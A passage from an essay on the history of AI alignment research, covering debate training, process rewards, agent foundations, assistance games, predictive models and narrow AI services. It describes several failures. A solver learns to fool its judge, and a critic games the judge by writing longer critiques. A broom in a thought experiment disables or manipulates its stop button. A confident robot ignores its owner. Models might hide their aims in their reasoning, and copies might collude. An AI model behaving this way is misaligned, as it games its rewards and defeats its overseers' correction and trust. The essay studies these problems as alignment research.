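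The judge first chooses a statement and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argue for three rounds, each writing at most 100 words per round. The one defending the truth might say that the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. Its opponent might reply that Congress had stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before a prototype flew. This reply is correct, but on its own it would probably confirm the judge's mistake. In the next round, the first debater can point out that Britain and France built Concorde anyway and that it carried paying passengers from 1976. The judge then chooses again.

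Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions. Even with debate, the judges did only a little better than chance, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Panels that weighted their members' votes reached 65.3 percent.

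AI judges did not benefit reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance. Debate relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, and the evidence for this is also mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued best for what they believed. But in Carro's panels of similar AI judges, members who began with the right answer changed their answer more often than members who began with the wrong one.

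### Foreclosed or early?

Those debates tested whether an argument helps a judge, but the original proposal was to train models by debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A Gemini model wrote a solution, then acted as a critic and looked for mistakes in it. A weaker Gemini model read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

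Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Debate, which adds a critic, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for a model rewarded directly for correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The judge's longer reliability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

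In early trials, the critic also won nearly every time by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which kept the critic from explaining some mistakes properly.

In the 2023 discussion of RLHF, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and methods that split up tasks to start giving interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. He was off by about a factor of a hundred. He thought the best argument that his work had achieved little was that researchers could have spent those years on methods that worked with small models and picked up the others later.

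Later results mostly support him on timing. Short debates between people didn't help judges in 2022. Kenton and colleagues recount that in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debate worked when skilled people argued but failed with GPT-4. In a 2024 experiment, judges became more accurate as the AI debaters got stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a likely reason. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Weak models could not meet the first condition on hard problems, however many people worked on them.

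So debate came too early, and RLHF didn't displace it. Most of the people who invented debate also built RLHF, and they kept working on both. More effort might still have produced some of the results a year or two sooner, since part of the recent progress came from adjusting the rules of the debate game, but the early failures don't show whether it would have.

Debate was meant for work where no answer key exists, and nobody has yet shown that it is better there. Switching to it would not require a new kind of model. Kenton and colleagues started with a Gemini model that already had supervised fine-tuning and added a critic to ordinary training with AI feedback, although Dung and Mai thought debate fitted poorly with the usual way of finishing a base model. Training is slower with debate because half of each batch goes to the critic. A developer who only wants a better judge may not need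 a full debate, since a single critique gave most of the benefit in the experiments with weak judges. Using a single critique is close to recursive reward modelling, in which one model helps a rater judge another.

### Rewarding each step

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It correctly works out that 17 × 20 is 340, then writes that 17 × 4 is 58, and finally that 340 + 58 is 408. The answer is right, but two of the three steps are wrong. Developers can reward such a solution in two ways, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines roughly like this:

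outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0

process reward = score for step 1 + score for step 2 + … + score for the last step

Suppose a model gets only one step of a three-step problem right but still reaches the correct answer. Its outcome reward is 1, the same as for a perfect solution. If each correct step scores 1, its process reward is also 1, but a perfect solution would get 3. Process rewards also give the model feedback on where it went wrong. Safety researchers had an extra reason to like them, because a model that gets credit only for results may learn any method that produces those results, including ones its developers would never approve.

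Researchers at DeepMind tried process rewards on mathematics in 2022. In 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which showed that human labels for individual steps could improve a model's reasoning, and released a large set of these labels. Process rewards were therefore usable while RLHF was spreading, but only in subjects like mathematics, where people can agree on whether a step is correct.

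The success of checkable answers held back process rewards, which score each step of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of 2025, used only outcome rewards, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The book adds that people believe OpenAI's reasoning models also used process rewards, but OpenAI has not published its training method. A program that compares a final answer with the right one takes almost no compute and is hard to exploit. Step scores usually come from another trained model, which can be biased and open to exploitation, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a model may reward reasoning that is fluent but wrong.

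Outcome rewards then made process rewards easier to produce. A step's score can be the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that point. To estimate it, a program has the model finish the solution from that step, for example, ten times. If six attempts end correctly, the step scores 0.6, and nobody has to label it. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes how the success of checkable answers drew new attention to process rewards, and how researchers moved from detailed feedback by people or AI to scores calculated from final results. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for judging final answers correctly also got better at finding the faulty step.

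Combining the two rewards can work better than rewarding outcomes alone. In *PRIME* (2026), using a second model to check whether the reasoning supported the answer raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.1 to 41.7 percent, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 43.2 to 47.1 percent. The paper attributes this to the check stopping the model from getting credit for lucky guesses like the one in the multiplication above.

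Process rewards are thus returning as an addition to checkable answers, and the switch takes little effort where a program can check the result. They would be more useful for preference training in areas such as legal advice, where there is no answer to compare with, but there the step scores would again depend on a fallible judge. Process rewards may also make models less safe. Developers read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is trying to do, and a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to write reasoning that hides its real aims. Li and colleagues write that their documents improve a model's reasoning without training on it directly, which they see as a possible advantage.

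## Which kinds of AI system and research programme lost ground?

Tagged text, debate and step rewards all start with a language model and change how developers train it. Other researchers wanted to build a different kind of machine, or to understand goal-seeking minds in general before anyone built a powerful one. Work on understanding such minds took up much of AI safety research until about 2016, when the field began to turn from theory to experiments.

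### The turn to experiments

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) chose five problems that people could study with the machine learning of the day, and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because the quickest route runs through it, or cover a mess so that it no longer sees one. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might need more human checks than anyone has time for, or use habits learned in the office in a factory where they are dangerous.

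The vase example shows how the paper turned a general worry into a technical one. Nobody can list every breakable thing in advance, so a designer might penalise any change to the room. The robot would then also try to stop people from moving things. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

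"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, as more philosophical and not much concerned with modern machine learning. Its authors knew the alternatives well. They discussed assistance games, one of the programmes that later lost ground, and thanked researchers from both camps. The six authors included Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, who went on to do much of the work that made RLHF and the chat assistant standard.

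Christiano made the strategic argument that November. He called an AI "prosaic" if its makers built it with known methods and without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought the chance of prosaic AI reaching human-level abilities was above 10 percent, and pointed out that researchers could start working on its alignment immediately because the methods already existed. Some people at MIRI thought the task was probably impossible. Christiano replied that nobody had an argument strong enough to rule out every solution, and that good evidence of impossibility would be valuable because it might persuade developers to change course. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he also expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did.

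Some researchers objected that safety methods tied to current technology might be useless by the time powerful AI arrived, just as cars made plans for clearing horse manure from New York pointless. Christiano's bet has held up so far, because the strongest systems are still large neural networks. Another criticism is that the 2016 paper looked for the causes of accidents inside the technical design process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 paper's problems with real cases and focuses on what the earlier framework leaves out.

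In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo says he thinks Christiano and MIRI both treated a deep understanding of intelligence as the opposite of prosaic alignment because they saw it mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch. But it might also help people align the neural networks that companies are going to build anyway. Few people worked on combining the two, which is the approach Ngo now favours.

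### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, where an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* introduces the subject with a scene from *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron.

Suppose the broom scores 1 point if the cauldron ends up full and 0 otherwise, and Mickey has a stop button that he will press one time in ten. The broom expects 0.9 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it breaks the button, so it breaks the button. Suppose Mickey also awards 1 point for stopping when he presses the button. If the cauldron sometimes leaks, trying to fill it may earn only 0.95 points on average, and the broom does better by tricking Mickey into pressing the button. If stopping is worth exactly as much as carrying on, the broom has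 no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to repair it if it breaks. MIRI researchers published work on this problem in 2015 but did not find a rule that avoided all these faults.

The problem is the same however an agent is built, so the researchers did not think they needed a real one to study. In *Agent foundations*, Altair describes days spent reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, without feeling the need for an experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and today's AI systems don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. He models his work on the theory of computation, much of which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, before anyone had a general-purpose electronic computer.

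In a long reply to the essay, a critic objects that people and current AI models are at least partly agents, so if we can learn nothing about either from a theory of agents, we have little reason to trust it about the first very powerful AI. The critic adds that we remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may be unusually easy to formalize. Another reader defends Altair, noting that Einstein and Galileo got lasting concepts from thought experiments and that most laboratory experiments also produce nothing lasting.

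The critic has the stronger argument. Turing could check his definition of computation against something familiar, a clerk following rules with pencil and paper. Agent foundations has no agreed equivalent, which makes its progress hard to judge but doesn't show that the programme failed.

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013, but between 2017 and 2020 the institute gave priority to a new, engineering-heavy line of research, according to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's leaders judged that the new research had "largely failed", but didn't say the same of agent foundations. Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale until June 2024, when the team left. Its sponsors, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly (MIRI newsletter, 2024).

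One reader found this odd because MIRI now wanted governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, and a halt would provide the time that slow theoretical work needs. A MIRI employee answered that the leaders did not have enough hope in this particular programme to keep supporting it, though he was glad it existed. Another employee, in a discussion of the fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency.

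A poor fit with the technology explains more of the early part of the decline than a lack of money does. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, and MIRI itself chose to put other work first. In the same discussion, a critic of MIRI quoted the reviewer Clara Collier's point that Yudkowsky once pictured hand-coded AI and doubted neural networks for years. The MIRI employee replied that the type of AI had never mattered to the argument. That is true of the broom's problem, but the type of AI does matter to the solution, because a perfect scoring rule would be hard to use on a network whose goals nobody wrote down.

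MIRI did try to close this gap. Taylor (2016) proposed eight areas of research on advanced machine learning, several of which already interested the wider field, and insisted on solutions that would still work for far more capable systems. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a reason to hesitate over Ngo's combination. It argues that a real science of artificial minds is probably necessary for alignment, but would make AI more powerful long before making it safe.

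The programme is now small. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month. Grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 he mentored four people and published a paper on how an agent can trust its own future versions. In January 2026 he wrote up ideas that others could test on neural networks (*Understanding Trust Project Update*, covering both years' work). Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a conference of about 35 people. The *Theory* pages of the 2025 review of the field list ten papers on agent foundations and ten on two closely related programmes, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 34 on evaluating what models can do. MIRI had become mainly a campaigning organisation. By June 2026 it was publishing daily commentary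 on AI news, including jobs and privacy, in the hope that readers would listen to its views on extinction (*Announcing*, 2026).

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a machine tries to give a person what they want without knowing at first what that is. It learns from what the person says and does, and allows for the possibility that its current guess may be wrong. Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Russell explained it to the general public in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*.

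Suppose a garden robot is 70 percent sure that its owner wants an old hedge gone. Removing the hedge gains 10 points if the robot is right and loses 10 if the owner loves the hedge. Leaving it alone scores 0. If the robot removes the hedge at once, its expected score is 7 − 3 = 4. If it asks first and the owner always answers correctly, it scores 10 points 70 percent of the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 7. The robot accepts correction because it is unsure what the owner wants, not because someone programmed it to.

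The reason for asking weakens if the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer, or if the robot becomes very confident:

| The robot and its owner | Remove at once | Ask and obey |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent sure, owner always right | 4 | 7 |
| 70 percent sure, owner wrong 1 time in 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 70 percent sure, owner wrong 2 times in 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 99 percent sure, owner wrong 1 time in 20 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

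In the last two rows the robot does better by ignoring its owner. MIRI researchers raised this objection early. A defender can answer that a robot with good grounds for being 99 percent sure would serve its owner better that way. But the robot may be confident and wrong, for example because its designer left what the owner wants off the list of possible goals. The approach therefore moves the safety problem to choosing that list.

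It is also hard to compute, because the machine has to assign a probability to every goal the person might have, then plan around what the person may do next. Amodei and colleagues liked the idea as a way to avoid harmful side effects, but in 2016 they thought the field was "still a long way away from practical systems". In 2025, researchers at Berkeley trained an assistant of this kind to help people build in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals, and it reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. That is real progress, though the possible goals in Minecraft are much more clearly defined than those in a conversation.

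Assistance games seem to have lost ground mainly because RLHF took over the part that was easy to use, which was learning from people what they want. RLHF reduces this to one reward model, so the finished assistant has no explicit estimate of how wrong the reward might be. That suited large language models, which don't come with a list of possible goals. Russell's programme had money and prominence, with a research centre at Berkeley and a well-known book, but some of its people went to industry. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 work, later led AI safety research at Google DeepMind.

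Developers could restore some of the uncertainty without a new kind of base model. For example, they could train several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and teach the assistant to ask a question when the reward models disagree. This would not answer the objection about confident machines, because all the reward models might share the same mistake.

### Systems that predict or explain

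A third group of researchers hoped to get useful knowledge from AI without giving it goals. Before 2020 they usually imagined an "oracle" that would answer questions and do nothing else. Base models came surprisingly close to this, but in the essay *Simulators* (2022) janus argued that they were better understood as simulators than as oracles.

A base model that predicts well should continue the record of a chess game between two beginners with a weak move, because that is what a beginner would probably play. An agent that wanted to win would instead choose the strongest move it could find. In janus's account, the network resembles the laws of physics, which produce both storms and calm weather without preferring either. The network can write characters that have goals without having goals itself.

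If a predictive model has no goals of its own, people might use it as an aid to thought and set the goals themselves. In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined a bolder plan, in which researchers give a model the opening of an important scientific paper from the future and let it write the rest. They identified a serious danger in this plan, because the model may infer that an AI probably wrote the future paper. If it also predicts that this AI is hostile, the most accurate continuation is whatever a hostile AI would write, so a model without goals can still produce text that serves a hostile AI's goals.

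The chess example also shows why purely predictive models sold badly. A customer who asks for help with a position wants a strong move, and post-training exists largely to make a model give the best answer instead of the most likely one. Ngo recalls that some people at DeepMind defended work on language models by arguing that these were a safer route to advanced AI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. The safety teams at all three leading laboratories then added reinforcement learning to their language models. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere, but some of the people who made it may have thought that a little reinforcement learning would do no harm.

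The engineering plan lost ground, but the theory did well. Anthropic's researchers now use a version of the theory, the persona selection model, to explain how finished assistants behave. Limited access to base models also held the plan back. OpenAI never made the GPT-4 base model generally available, so outsiders who wanted to work with a strong predictor had to use models whose parameters they could download.

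Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a different design in 2025. His Scientist AI would have two parts, one that comes up with theories to explain the evidence and one that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If someone asks whether a drug damages the liver, a base model predicts what a person would write, including popular mistakes. Scientist AI would treat what people have written as evidence to explain, so a thousand websites repeating one rumour would not count as a thousand observations. If several theories fit the data, it would weigh them all and report its uncertainty.

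Bengio doesn't expect companies to give up agents immediately, so he also suggests using Scientist AI as a guard. An agent planning to delete a database would first submit its plan. If Scientist AI estimated a 3 percent chance of serious harm and the operator had set a limit of 1 percent, the plan would not go ahead. This makes the proposal much easier to apply to the products companies sell. But the guard has to understand the agent's plans well enough to judge them. Dung and Mai also thought Scientist AI was vulnerable to developers' reluctance to pay for safety and to a jump in AI capabilities.

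Scientist AI was still a research plan when Bengio published it, so calling it a failure is misleading. By then the leading companies had spent years on assistants and were turning them into agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the design, with about $30 million from donors. That is enough for a serious research group but far less than the leading laboratories spend. The programme's late start and the resulting shortage of money explain its lost ground better than any known flaw does.

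### Many services instead of one assistant

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned in 2019 whether anyone needed a general AI agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* he described a world of AI services, each with a limited task. To design a bridge, an engineer might use one service to propose shapes, another to calculate loads and a third to estimate costs, then choose between the results. Each service would complete its task and have no goals beyond it. Together the services could outperform any human team, and other services could help develop better ones.

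Drexler argued that society could have most of the benefits of very advanced AI without handing control to a single system with broad, long-term goals. He did not claim that agents were impossible or that services would always be safe, since people could misuse them. Critics answered that agents would outcompete services anyway. Gwern had argued in 2016 that a system able to act, run its own tests and choose its own data would learn faster than a tool that waits for a person, and would be worth more to its owner.

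Drexler's idea of building a separate system for each task lost ground first. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and write simple programs after a few examples, and later models did most of these things better than the specialised systems they replaced. What a model learns from one kind of text helps it with others, so a company that trained a hundred narrow models would pay more and often get worse results. This part of the programme failed on its merits, at least as a forecast of what would be efficient.

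Drexler's picture was more accurate as a description of how companies organise their products. One model may write code while a second checks it and a third looks for misuse, each with its own instructions and permissions. But all three may be copies of the same network. Drexler's safety argument depended partly on the services being different from one another, so that one could catch another's mistakes. Copies are more likely to miss the same mistakes, and they may be more likely to cooperate with each other against their instructions.

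No laboratory took up the programme as a whole, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. More money probably would not have changed the result, because a funder could have paid for narrow systems but could not have made customers prefer them.

### Was safety research more a matter of chance?

In an online discussion of lock-in, one participant suggested that AI research would probably have arrived at something like deep learning anyway, while AI safety could have developed in many ways because it got so little clear feedback from results. If the field had started with Russell or machine-learning engineers instead of Yudkowsky, agent foundations might not exist, and researchers might have spent those years on fairness or on images that fool a classifier.

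Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a reason to take this seriously. Much AI capabilities research can be judged mainly by whether a number went up, while at least some alignment research is much harder to evaluate. The contrast should not be overstated, since deep learning also benefited by luck from graphics chips that manufacturers had developed for video games.

Agent foundations fits the claim best. Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this belief was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. His change of mind might have come years later, or not at all. The programme's time at MIRI ended because its sponsors lost hope in it, not because of an experiment, and different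 sponsors might have kept funding it.

The claim only partly fits assistance games. Researchers had been trying to infer people's goals from their behaviour since about 2000, so somebody would probably have applied the idea to safety. RLHF then produced results within months on models that companies already had, something the full version of an assistance game could not do.

Path dependence is a poor explanation for the decline of pure predictors and narrow services. They lost ground because customers preferred assistants and general models did better work, both of which would probably have happened regardless of who was writing about safety. Drexler's safety argument for narrow services lost to plentiful evidence about usefulness. Nobody gave the same jobs to one general agent and to a set of separately trained services and compared the harm each did.
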